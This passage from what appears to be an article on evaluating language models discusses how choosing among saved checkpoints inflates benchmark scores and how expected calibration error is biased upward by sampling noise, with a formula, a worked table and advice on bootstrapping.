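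Choosing among saved versions of one model has a similar effect. Wang, Yang and colleagues saved the model every 20 steps for up to 2,000 steps and reported the version with the best average on the six test benchmarks. For the algebra problem, that average was 35.0%. Choosing the best version separately for each benchmark would have raised it to 36.6%. The extra 1.6 points are small compared with the reported 17-point gain, but as large as many differences between training methods.

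### Sampling error in ECE

These retests measured accuracy, but calibration scores have the same problems, plus the upward bias in ECE mentioned earlier. To estimate its size, suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers $N$ independent questions, each with a probability $a$ of being right, and a researcher sorts the answers into $B$ equal groups. The average absolute size of a chance fluctuation is about 0.8 standard deviations, so

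$$\text{expected ECE} \approx 0.8\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)\,B}{N}}$$

The true ECE is zero, but at 80% accuracy the expected measured values are:

| Questions | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.070 | 0.097 | 0.131 |
| 500 | 0.032 | 0.045 | 0.064 |
| 2,000 | 0.016 | 0.023 | 0.032 |

Doubling the number of groups raises the measured ECE by about 40%, and halving the measured ECE requires four times as many questions. Two models' ECEs are therefore comparable only if the researchers used the same grouping and a similar number of questions.

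The upward bias in ECE nearly disappears when a model is overconfident in every group, because the gaps then all have the same sign and chance fluctuations mostly cancel. A fall in ECE from 0.20 to 0.03 on 2,000 questions is therefore real, though the remaining 0.03 may be mostly noise. A difference between 0.03 and 0.04 on the same test is weak evidence of which model is better calibrated.

Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for simple averages but allows it for more complicated scores, and ECE is one of these. A researcher can resample whole questions, keeping all the answers to each one together, and recalculate both models' ECEs on every resampled set. The spread of the differences between the two ECEs shows how much the comparison depends on which questions were in the test, but bootstrapping does not remove the upward bias in ECE.
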